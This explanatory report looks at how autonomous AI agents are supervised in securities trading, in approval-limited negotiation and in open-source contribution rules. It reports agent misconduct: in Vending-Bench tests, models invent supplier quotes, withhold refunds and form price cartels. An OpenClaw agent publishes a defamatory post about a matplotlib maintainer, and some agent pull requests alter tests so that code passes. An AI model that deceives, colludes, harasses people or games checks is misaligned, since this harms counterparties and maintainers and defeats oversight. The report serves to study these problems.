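The advisory committee therefore recommended adding a system called limit up/limit down, which prevents trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band, trading can continue within it and returns to normal as soon as somebody is willing to trade at a price inside it. Trading pauses fully only if nobody does so within a short time. A band would have stopped Procter & Gamble's shares from selling at steadily lower prices while buyers worked out what was happening.

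American exchanges began introducing these limits in 2013. The NYSE had to give up its own pauses, which it considered beneficial and had long promoted to investors and listed companies, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures*. A common rule can therefore reduce protection when it replaces a stricter local one. In this case the loss was probably small, since traders who wanted to avoid the NYSE's pauses could already trade elsewhere.

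The common limits also covered only part of the market. The committee asked regulators to clarify whether options and futures on a share should keep trading while the share was at its limit. If they did, a trader could still bet against the company without selling its shares.

### Dark-pool caps in Europe

Stricter rules for one type of venue can send trading to another. A dark pool is a trading venue that doesn't show orders to other traders before a deal. This helps large investors, whose plans to sell might otherwise become known and lower the price before they sell. But if too much trading is hidden, public quotes become less informative. In 2018, the European Union began capping most dark trading in each share at 4% of the share's total trading for any one venue and 8% for all venues combined, measured over a year. A breach led to a six-month suspension, and the first suspensions, in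 March 2018, affected hundreds of shares.

Much of the trading stayed off ordinary public exchanges. Some went into large block trades, which were exempt from the caps, and some to banks that trade directly with their clients. Periodic auctions, which collect orders for a fraction of a second and match them at a single price, also grew quickly. They technically complied with the rule but revealed little before matching orders, which gave investors much of the privacy they had wanted from dark pools.

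The caps left European investors several legal ways to trade privately, but American clients who wanted to avoid a broker's checks had nowhere else to trade the same shares at that speed, because the market access rule covered every exchange and the alternative trading systems that compete with them. Some fast traders gave up those strategies instead of taking them to another venue. They could still have moved to markets outside the rule, such as foreign exchange or futures, but such moves wouldn't appear in the study's sample of stocks.

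### AI trading agents in 2026

The market access rule makes no exception for AI. According to FINRA's *Market Access*, a broker is responsible for all trading under its identifier, including its clients' orders. If a hobbyist lets an OpenClaw agent trade shares through an online brokerage account and neither approves nor monitors the trades, the broker still has to check the orders before they reach an exchange. These checks protect other traders from the agent's largest mistakes, even if those traders don't know how closely the owner supervises it.

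Exchanges have less protection against an agent that misbehaves within its limits than against one that exceeds them. For instance, an agent could try to mislead other traders by posting quotes it plans to cancel, without exceeding its credit limit or making an obvious mistake. Surveillance staff may detect the pattern afterwards. The Bank of England warned in 2025 that trading models might also learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Checking the size of each order would do little to prevent that.

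Regulators have mostly applied existing duties to AI agents. FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, has a new section on generative AI. Its concerns about agents, as summarized by the consultancy iason, include agents exceeding their intended scope, decisions that are hard to audit, and badly designed incentives. FINRA advises firms to consider restricting what agents can access, tracking their actions and setting guardrails, but this is guidance, not a new set of trading rules.

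Law firms disagree slightly about how much changes when a program can act. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) argues that a financial firm's duties to supervise and keep records then change materially. DLA Piper (2025) puts more emphasis on what stays the same, since the existing rules on supervision, records and fair dealing already apply. It reads FINRA's report as expecting at least some human oversight or modified quality checks when a firm uses generative AI to help supervise its business. These safeguards matter because an AI checker could miss the same problems as the AI trader it checks.

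Europe has similar rules. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, a firm that gives clients direct electronic access must monitor their trading and keep it within preset limits. A firm that trades by algorithm must also be able to cancel all its unfilled orders at once. National regulators enforce these duties, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates their work. In Britain, the Bank of England's regulatory arm has expected banks since 2018 to approve trading algorithms before use and keep an inventory of them. This kind of approval is less reliable for an AI agent that keeps learning, because the program in use may gradually diverge from the one the bank tested.

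Cryptocurrency is the clearest gap. The American rule covers shares, options, exchange-traded funds, debt securities and certain swaps, but not bitcoin itself. Many crypto exchanges let customers connect their own programs without a broker. The exchange may check that the customer has enough money, but it doesn't have to apply the broker's other checks. On some decentralised exchanges, anyone with a digital wallet can trade. The hobbyist's agent could therefore face a broker's checks when it buys shares but none when it buys bitcoin.

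Crypto exchanges also have no common price limits. If one pauses trading in a falling coin, the others can continue, much as other stock exchanges could when the NYSE paused in 2010. Sellers can then move to any exchange that still has buyers, so an exchange that pauses alone may lose customers and still fail to stop the fall.

The two kinds of market are connected. Since 2024, funds that hold bitcoin have traded on American stock exchanges, where brokers must check every order. The value of those funds depends on the price of bitcoin, which trades around the clock on venues without such checks. If an unchecked agent sold a large amount of bitcoin by mistake, traders in the funds would have to lower their quotes or risk buying at an outdated, higher price. Their brokers' checks, even working as intended, couldn't stop the price from falling, just as stock exchanges in 2010 couldn't stop a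 fall that began in futures.

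## Does an agent that must ask permission get worse deals?

A broker's check delays a trading program by microseconds, while waiting for a manager's approval can delay a purchasing agent by a weekend. How much the delay worsens the deal depends mainly on what the other side can do in the meantime. Needing permission can even help, because a negotiator who isn't free to concede is sometimes harder to pressure.

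### The advantage of the first offer

The best evidence that a late offer loses comes from *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which simulated a market where language models acted for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent might have to order certain dishes from a restaurant with outdoor seating. It could search for restaurants, exchange messages with their agents, receive offers and pay, but it didn't know in advance which ones could meet the request or at what price. An order had value to the customer only if it met every requirement, and the customer's gain was that value minus the price. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and a second version replaced the restaurants with contractors.

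The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some smaller open models. When the researchers gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini came very close to the best possible result for customers. But the order of offers strongly affected which business won. Agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely accepted the third.

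Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding quickly. That figure compares first offers with third offers, and it doesn't hold in every case. The advantage was smallest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, with first offers winning 60% of the time and third offers 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Even at those rates, a contractor whose quotes slipped from first place to third while a manager approved them would win about 13 jobs in every 100 instead of 60, and would need 4.5 times the profit on each job to earn as much.

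The bias toward first offers hurts customers only when later offers are better, and another of the experiments suggests that this happens. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65% with Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them.

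These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices among real New York hotels, presenting each choice twice with the order of the options switched. Five models, all small ones that anyone can download and run, picked whichever hotel came first 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23 picked the first hotel at most 81% of the time, and newer commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded strongly to price.

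Kireyev's models saw all the options at once, so this result doesn't show that newer models have stopped accepting the first offer. The leading models in Magentic Marketplace also did well under those conditions, choosing about equally among three identical businesses in a list. Their bias appeared when offers arrived one after another and an agent could accept one before seeing the rest. The order of a list also still matters. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how much extra a seller can charge by adding a marketing phrase, found that AI shopping agents strongly favour the first option. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites an earlier test in which such agents chose a product from the top half of the page 77% of the time.

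Moving first can also influence the price. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), language models traded in a simulated market where buyers and sellers posted offers. The first offer pulled the other side's opening offers towards it, though those traders were free to ignore it. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) tested negotiations over a camera that the seller first offered at either $520 or $550. The final price was generally higher when the seller opened at $550, and the average price was lowest when the buyer made the first offer. An agent that needs approval before naming a price may therefore lose this advantage, unless its principal approves an opening offer in advance.

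It also matters which side has to wait. In a market like Bansal and colleagues', a seller that waits for approval loses customers, but a buyer that waits may do better, because the manager can compare the second and third offers that arrive in the meantime. The pause would force the agent to consider more than the first offer, which most of the models failed to do on their own. This works for restaurant meals, because the restaurant can serve other customers without running out, but much less well for the hobbyist's second-hand motor, since there is only one.

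### Firms that change prices at different speeds

When a slow seller competes with a fast one, both may end up charging more. Suppose two shops with no costs sell similar products, and each sells 12 − 2p + r units a day, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If both choose prices at the same time, each does best by charging $4 and earns $32 a day.

Now suppose one shop can change its price only once a week, because a manager has to approve it, while the other can respond within the hour. If the slow shop charges s, the fast shop does best by charging 3 + s/4. Each dollar the slow shop adds therefore leads the fast one to add 25 cents, which makes raising prices less risky for the slow shop. The slow shop does best by charging $4.29, and the fast shop then charges $4.07. The slow shop earns $32.14, which is less than the fast shop's $33.15 but slightly more than it earned when both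 were equally fast. Customers pay more at both shops.

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that large American online retailers that changed prices less often charged more for the same allergy medicines. Of the five retailers they studied, two could change prices hourly, one daily and two weekly. The daily retailer charged about 10% more than the hourly ones, and the weekly retailers about 30% more. They estimate that competing at different speeds raised average prices by about 5%, without any agreement between the retailers. The retailers also differ in other ways, such as which customers they attract, so speed may not explain the whole gap.

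*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found a different result at petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. The researchers had no record of which stations adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it reacted to rivals. Where two stations competed, profit margins didn't change if only one adopted the software, but they rose if both did, by 28% according to an early version of the study. The rise took about a year to appear, which would fit software gradually learning not to undercut its rival.

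The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Stations without the software already changed their prices several times a day, so the gap in speed may have been too small to produce the effect Brown and MacKay describe. The higher margins seem to have come instead from two programs adjusting to each other. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) cites simulations in which pricing algorithms reached high prices without communicating.

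Drivers could therefore benefit from a station where a person still approves each price, even if its owner would earn more by handing the job to software that eventually stopped competing. But neither study recorded who approved the prices. A retailer may update its prices weekly because of an old computer system, and a station that buys pricing software may still have a manager who checks the results. A supervised agent can also be as fast as any other if its manager approves a pricing rule once instead of each price.

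### How limited authority can help

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argues the opposite, that a negotiator can gain by having less authority. Most negotiations have a range of prices that both sides would prefer to no deal. Within that range, each side would rather concede than lose the deal, and each knows that the other would too. The price they settle on depends largely on how far each expects the other to concede. If one side can show that it is unable to concede, the other must accept its terms or lose the deal.

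In one of Schelling's examples, a legislature restricts what its country's negotiators can accept, which lets them hold a position that wouldn't be credible if they were free to agree to anything. Negotiating through an agent can have the same effect when the agent has visible instructions that it can't change. A company's AI purchasing agent fits this description well, since it can't be embarrassed or worn down into exceeding its authority, at least if the payment system enforces the limit.

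Suppose a buyer and a seller can make a deal that creates a surplus of 100, and two negotiators with full authority would split it equally. If the buyer's principal refuses to approve any deal that gives the buyer less than 60, and the seller has nobody else to deal with, the seller will accept 40 rather than get nothing. The buyer gets 60 instead of 50 because its agent couldn't accept less.

If a rival buyer needs no approval and will close at once on terms that leave the seller 50, the seller prefers 50 to 40 and deals with the rival. The supervised buyer then gets nothing.

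A strict limit therefore helps a buyer when the seller has no good alternative and hurts when it has one. If the principal insists on r, the seller gets at most 100 − r, and it agrees only if that is at least as much as it could get elsewhere. If the buyer can't tell in advance what the seller's alternative is, the limit's value depends on how often rival buyers appear. If a buyer with full authority always gets 50, and one with the limit gets 60 when no rival appears and nothing when one does, the limit improves the buyer's average result only if rivals appear in fewer than one negotiation in six.

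In the example, the buyer gains from being unable to concede, not from having to wait. An agent allowed to accept immediately any deal worth at least 60, but nothing less, would bargain just as strongly without the delay. Waiting for approval is a separate disadvantage, because the seller can't be sure of the answer. Suppose the principal would actually accept 45, which would leave the seller 55. If the rival's offer of 50 will be gone by Monday, the seller should wait only if it thinks the chance of approval is above 91%.

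The manufacturer's $5,000 approval limit could help it get a lower price. The hobbyist can accept a provisional price of $6,200, which a manager may reject on Monday, or sell the motor today for $5,000, which needs no approval. If the motor would otherwise be worth nothing to the hobbyist, the lower price is the better choice whenever the chance of approval is below about 81%. If another buyer offers $6,000 immediately, the limit gives the manufacturer no such advantage.

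The seller also has to believe the limit is real. Human negotiators often invent a strict boss, and a seller's agent has no obvious way to tell a real limit from a bluff. New payment systems might help. Bansal and colleagues mention Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses cryptographically signed "mandates" for purchases by agents. If a mandate stated the most an agent could spend, the agent could in principle prove its limit to a seller.

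But revealing a generous limit can lead to a worse deal. If the seller learns that the principal would ratify 30 or more, it may offer exactly 30. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for individuals, therefore counts it as a breach of confidentiality when an agent discloses its principal's limit. Schelling's argument favours disclosure only when the limit is stricter than the deal the agent would otherwise get. Strict limits can also prevent a deal. If the seller's principal also insists on 60, no division of 100 satisfies both principals, and two well-supervised agents fail to make a deal that two unsupervised ones would have made easily.

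Even without a rival, delay can greatly reduce what both sides gain from a deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models bargained over supplies without knowing everything about each other's position. They reached agreement about 99% of the time and captured about 95% of the available surplus. But they took about three rounds on average, and after subtracting the value lost to delay, only about 66% of the surplus was left. Ideal negotiators would have needed one or two rounds and kept at least 93%. This delay came from haggling, but a buyer and seller who need the goods soon would lose value in the same way while waiting for a manager's approval. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* also suggests that an agent's guardrails could work as a credible commitment of the kind Schelling described, though it doesn't test this.

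### Stronger and weaker negotiators

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes agents bargaining over goods that people really wanted to sell. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they would sell, what they wanted to buy and at what prices. Each employee's agent then traded on the company's Slack with a budget of $100. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

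Opus, the stronger model, got better results than Haiku. In the mixed markets, participants completed about two more deals when they had Opus. Across all four markets, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more for the same item than a seller with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was selling. Anthropic notes that its price estimates could overstate the effect if Opus was also better at finding promising deals.

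Participants barely noticed the difference between Opus's deals and Haiku's. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Baronchelli points out that participants couldn't compare their deal with the one they might have got.

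None of the agents asked anyone for approval, and Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should be deployed this way in the real world. Approval would probably have caught some mistakes, such as when one participant's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the participant already owned. But people who thought a poor price was fair after seeing the deal would probably have approved it beforehand. To protect them, an approval request would have to include something to compare the price with, such as recent sales of similar items.

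*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found large differences between models when agents bargained over consumer products. Some agents spent more than their budget or accepted unreasonable deals. A spending limit in the payment system would stop the overspending without anyone having to monitor the agent. A bad deal within the budget is harder to prevent, because somebody has to recognise it as bad.

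An agent that follows a company's rules on polite conduct may bargain as well as one that doesn't, since a courteous style doesn't seem to be a handicap. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held an international competition in which people wrote instructions for agents that then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better on every main measure, although dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share of the value. In Project Deal, aggressive instructions made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices at the start, and aggressive buyers paid no less than others.

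These experiments vary the agents' skill or style, not their oversight. The choice of model alone can have a large effect on price. Given the same options, the models in PriceBench booked hotels at average prices from $247 to $393 a night.

A fair test would use the same model throughout and randomly assign some agents an approval delay, some a strict limit and some neither, both with and without rivals. If Schelling is right, agents with a strict limit should do better when they bargain alone and worse when rivals can close a deal immediately. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* is partly relevant because it checks whether agents take binding steps only within their authority and ask before exceeding it. But it is designed to measure how faithfully an agent serves its principal, so it can't by itself show how asking permission affects the deals a company gets.

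### Training agents to resist exploitation

If cautious agents lose deals, their principals may want tougher ones. Anthropic has tried something like this in training. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the previous model, Opus 4.7, had training focused on business skills and on withstanding hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misconduct, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

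In Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, a model spends a simulated year running a vending machine business. It starts with $500, negotiates with suppliers by email and sets its own prices. Opus 4.8 showed none of the clear misconduct of its predecessor, Opus 4.7, but it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 finished with $2,992 and Opus 4.7 with $10,937. At high effort the gap was much smaller, with $5,787 for Opus 4.8 and $7,971 for Opus 4.7.

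Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several models operate machines at the same location and can email one another. In these tests, Opus 4.7 invented quotes from other suppliers to get better prices, and it paid none of the hundreds of refunds that customers requested for faulty items. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no such deception by the newer model. Opus 4.8 still joined price-fixing cartels, though less often than earlier models had.

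Anthropic says only that the training contributed to the misconduct, and the two models also differ in other ways. Comparing them therefore can't show how much of the improvement, or of the lost income, came from removing that training. Commercial success also doesn't require deception. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena while quoting real prices to suppliers and refunding every customer, although it joined price cartels.

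Anthropic said in May 2026 that it was working on training that would improve business skills without encouraging misconduct. Its next models still engaged in misconduct in Andon Labs' tests. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June, formed cartels in 9 of 12 simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. It also lied to suppliers about having competing quotes. In August, Claude Opus 5 set a record on Vending-Bench while fabricating bids, breaking truces with competitors and ignoring refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). One competitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

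The simulations may exaggerate how badly these agents would behave in a real business. A profile of the testing company, *Andon Labs*, quotes a threat in the instructions for one Arena test to shut down the less profitable agents. A model may also behave worse if it realises that nobody will be hurt. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes the model reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation.

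Fable 5 refused to do some things, such as commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs suggests that the model's refusals depended more on how easily others could detect an act than on how much harm it would do, but warns against reading too much into one test. Invented quotes and quiet price-fixing are harder to detect than outright fraud. All of these agents worked without human supervision, so we can't tell from the tests whether a manager who checked the quotes would have stopped the lying. If Andon Labs is right, suppliers would have the most to fear from agents whose principals rarely check what those agents tell other people.

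## Can the contribution rules of shared codebases survive unsupervised coding agents?

Volunteers who maintain open-source software already deal with agents whose principals rarely check the agents' contributions. Anyone can read and copy an open-source project's code, but only its maintainers can change the official version. Everyone else has to open a pull request, which is a proposed change with an explanation. A maintainer reads the code, questions the author, then either merges the change into the project or closes the request.

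This system relied on effort that nobody had to enforce, because contributors could not avoid it. Writing even a plausible change to an unfamiliar program used to take knowledge and time, which limited how many proposals arrived, as *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) explains. Maintainers therefore had time to read what strangers sent, and some of those strangers later became maintainers themselves. When the developers of Ghostty, a terminal program, tightened their rules, they wrote that coding agents had "eliminated the natural effort-based backpressure" on poor contributions.

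Suppose a pull request takes an hour to review, and a good one saves the maintainer three hours of work. Reading strangers' requests is worthwhile only if more than a third of them are good. If 40 out of 80 are good, the maintainer should read them all. If agents send another 60 and all of them are bad, only 29% are good, and the maintainer would save time by ignoring strangers. The 40 people who sent good work would no longer be able to contribute, much as owners of good cars leave the market in Akerlof's model.

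### How many pull requests agents send, and how many projects accept

Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, collected 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had opened by August 2025. The total has since grown enormously. GitHub, the site that hosts most of these projects, reported that agents were opening more than 17 million a month in June 2026, according to Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*

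Projects accept much of this work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that in GitHub repositories (project code collections) with at least 500 stars, a measure of popularity, 61% of the agent pull requests that had reached a decision were merged. The rate varies widely by agent. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found an average of 83% for OpenAI's Codex but 45% for GitHub's Copilot.

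*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which popular projects accepted human pull requests more often than agents' ones. Developers' own pull requests were also accepted more often than those they had made using Claude Code. But a rejection doesn't always mean the code was bad. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. In other cases, the reviewer abandoned the request or somebody else had already proposed the same change.

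These figures can't show how loosely supervised agents perform. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes that the AIDev data doesn't distinguish agents that acted alone from those that a person had told to act. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that maintainers assign tasks to Copilot, whereas the agent Devin can explore a codebase and select tasks. AIDev also identifies agents by bot accounts, labels and other traces, so it misses any agent that uses an ordinary account and leaves no trace.

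Reviewers appear to be struggling. Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring developers' work, compared periods of low and high AI use at its clients. The median pull request spent about 5.4 times as long in review when AI use was highest, and the number merged without review was 31% higher. *Who Finishes the Job?* also cites a finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests have no record of human review. Some of these may still have been checked, because developers increasingly check code in a conversation with the agent, which leaves no comments on the pull request. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were less likely than people's to get a review, but the gap was narrowing.

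*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites research showing that automated reviews have overtaken human ones in projects that adopt coding agents. Automated review may shorten the queue, but it carries the same risk of shared blind spots as using AI to check AI traders.

### The contributions maintainers don't want

Maintainers call low-quality AI contributions "slop". Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop. They found 1,786, in only 76 of the repositories. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and stayed at about that level in June and July.

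Projects merged 11 of the 1,786. Of the others that had closed, half closed within about six hours. The low acceptance rate is unsurprising, since maintainers have little reason to apply the label to work they welcome. The total is also a minimum, because many projects may deal with slop without labelling it.

The 1,786 requests came from 1,074 accounts, and the typical account had sent only one. Some requests duplicated work already under way, and others fixed problems that couldn't occur in practice. A few changed or removed the project's automatic checks so that the code would pass. A rule that code must pass its tests gives little protection if contributors can rewrite the tests unnoticed.

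Careful newcomers may also be harmed. Afroz and colleagues projected earlier trends in 294 repositories into 2025 and compared the projection with what happened. Pull requests rose above the projection, but one-time contributors had their work merged 18% less often than projected. This group probably includes careless users of AI and beginners who would have stayed if someone had helped them. The method also can't separate AI's effects from those of other changes in 2025, because there was no comparable group of projects that AI hadn't reached.

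Maintainers have less reason to help beginners if they can't tell whether a beginner wrote the code. On a mailing list for open-source mentors, some said they had enjoyed correcting newcomers' mistakes because the mistakes showed what the newcomer had misunderstood. Now they felt they were checking a machine's work for free. One mentor's project had stopped assigning tasks to newcomers.

### Why curl ended its bug bounty

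In January 2026, the developers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, ended their six-year-old bug bounty, which paid people who reported genuine security flaws. According to Afroz and colleagues, AI-generated reports had reduced the share of valid reports from roughly one in six to between one in 20 and one in 30. If each report takes an hour to check, finding one real flaw would take 20 to 30 hours instead of six.

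A reward makes the problem worse because AI reduces the cost of writing a report but not the cost of checking it. Suppose a bounty pays $500 for a valid report. Someone who spends $300 worth of time on a report needs at least a 60% chance of being right to break even, while someone whose agent writes one for $1 needs only a 1 in 500 chance. Even an honest sender may submit such a report if they are willing to let someone else find out whether it is true.

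Ending the bounty removes this incentive, but it also stops paying careful researchers. When the Linux kernel's developers began receiving the same AI-generated reports repeatedly, they took the narrower step of directing those reports away from the private list they use for sensitive security problems.

### An agent's attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, wrote in a post that it has about 130 million downloads a month (quoted in jmason.ie, 2026). Matplotlib requires a human who understands the change to be involved in any new code. Shambaugh closed the request.

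Willison describes how the agent replied with a link to a post on its own blog accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The post was about 1,100 words long and included invented facts. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, usually when the commenters had read its post but not his account or the original discussion.

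Shambaugh had reserved the task for beginners. Describing the problem and measuring the possible gain had taken him longer than writing the code would have, but he wanted a newcomer to learn from it. An agent could complete the task without giving the project a new contributor. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they wouldn't have merged it from anyone.

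The person who had set up the agent came forward anonymously days later. This operator had told the OpenClaw agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and to keep a blog so the operator could read about its work. When the agent reported comments on its pull requests, the operator usually told it "you respond, dont ask me". The operator described the arrangement as "min supervision" and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

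The agent reported the angry reaction to its operator, who told it only to act more professionally and left it running for six days after the attack. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so none of those companies could see everything the agent did.

The agent's instructions encouraged stubbornness but didn't ask it to harass anyone. They called it a programming god and told it not to "stand down", but also not to be offensive. The agent could edit these instructions, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared. We can't be sure the operator's account is true. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. Activity records support the first explanation, since the post appeared eight hours into 59 hours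 of continuous work, but they can't rule out a message from the operator during that time.

Matplotlib's rule kept the change out, partly because the agent made little effort to hide what it was. But enforcing the rule exposed Shambaugh to a harmful attack, while the agent lost almost nothing by being refused. Maintainers who expect such attacks have less reason to enforce their rules openly. The attacks are probably still rare, since contributors in Raskin and colleagues' study protested only 4.1% of the decisions, mostly in the ordinary ways people object to a rejection.

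The case isn't unique. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent that wrote blog posts complaining about its ban. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the UK AI Security Institute announced in August 2026 that an Anthropic model under test had pressured a real open-source maintainer.

### From disclosure to closed doors

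Most projects that have written rules on AI allow it. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examined 281 policies, mainly from the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub. About 83% permit or encourage AI-written code, while 15% forbid it. Two thirds require substantial human involvement, such as reviewing and understanding the code, and 43% make the human contributor accountable. But the researchers found policies in only 245 of the 2,000 repositories, about 12%.

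The table shows how some well-known projects and platforms limit contributions, and an obvious way around each rule.

| Rule | Example | How a loosely supervised agent might get through |
|---|---|---|
| A person answers for the change | The Linux kernel requires a person to sign off on it. LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, bans agents from acting in its spaces without human approval. | Its owner approves code without reading it. |
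| Disclosure | Linux and LLVM ask contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag when they use AI. | It leaves out the tag. |
| Prior agreement | The Rust programming language allows AI-generated changes only if contributors disclose them, arrange them beforehand and test them well. They must also be noncritical. | It passes as a human contributor. |
| Vouching | Ghostty automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for. | It earns trust with good work and becomes careless later. |
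| A ban on AI | Click, a Python library, doesn't allow AI-generated contributions. | It hides its use of AI. |
| A cap | GitHub lets projects limit how many open pull requests an outsider can have. | It uses several accounts. |
| No outside code | The Ladybird web browser accepts code only from its maintainers. | It can't, but neither can a careful newcomer. |

Disclosure rules and bans depend largely on contributors' honesty. A careful contributor who discloses AI use may face extra questions or immediate rejection, while a careless one who stays silent might pass as a person. Vouching is harder to evade because the project doesn't have to detect AI, but it requires someone in the project to know the newcomer.

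Differences between projects' rules can also lead people who want to comply to break them by mistake. Some projects require a tag naming the AI, while others forbid the credit that certain agents add automatically. An agent that learned its habits in one project could break the rules of the next. The rules also keep changing. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 policy files devoted to AI, of which 84 dated from 2026, and maintainers had already revised about half of all 92.

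OpenAI gave a different reason when it stopped accepting outside code for its Codex agent, saying that the code was now fairly easy to write with Codex. If a maintainer can write code with almost no effort, a stranger's finished change may be worth less than a clear description of the problem.

### Whether the rules work

Nobody seems to have measured whether these rules improve review. Treude and Baltes read 50 policies, announcements and essays published between October 2025 and October 2026. Most of the measurements in these documents came from companies, many of which sell related tools, and none tested whether a proposed remedy improved review.

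Raskin and colleagues' figures suggest that caps on open requests would help less than they appear to. Click received 291 slop requests from 256 accounts, so even a limit of one request per account in total would have stopped just 35 of them, or 12%. For Transformers, a library run by the AI company Hugging Face, the same limit would have stopped 156 of 454, or 34%. A real cap would probably stop fewer, because people could send another request after the first closed.

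Disclosure doesn't seem reliable either. Contributors disclosed AI use at the start in only 13.9% of the slop requests in the study, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. These figures don't measure compliance, because some projects didn't require disclosure and some contributors may not have used AI. They also leave out contributors who disclosed AI use and did good work.

Maintainers still do most of the enforcement. They flagged 97.5% of the slop requests and made 90% of the closures. In 439 cases they gave no reason, and in another 117 a maintainer said the work looked AI-generated. Skipping the explanation saves time, but a beginner then can't learn from the rejection or show that the maintainer made a mistake.

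The number of requests labelled as slop stopped growing after May 2026. Rules may have begun to deter people, or maintainers may have grown tired of labelling. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare projects that adopted a rule with similar ones that didn't. Treude and Baltes plan such a study, which would also examine whether newcomers find other ways to take part.

Alejandro Revilla, the founder of the payment software project jPOS, suggests that outsiders submit instructions for an AI instead of code written by their own agents. Maintainers would improve the instructions and then run them themselves. Because the project would oversee the agent that wrote the code, maintainers wouldn't need to know how closely a stranger had supervised an agent. They would still have to read the instructions, pay for the AI and check the result. Treude and Baltes found no project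 that reported using this method.

### Conflicts between agents inside a codebase

Rules about who may contribute don't prevent conflicts between agents that already have access. In one Anthropic experiment, groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a game in a shared repository. With 80 agents, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and they abandoned the work. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged more, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked in shared files and still merged most of their changes.

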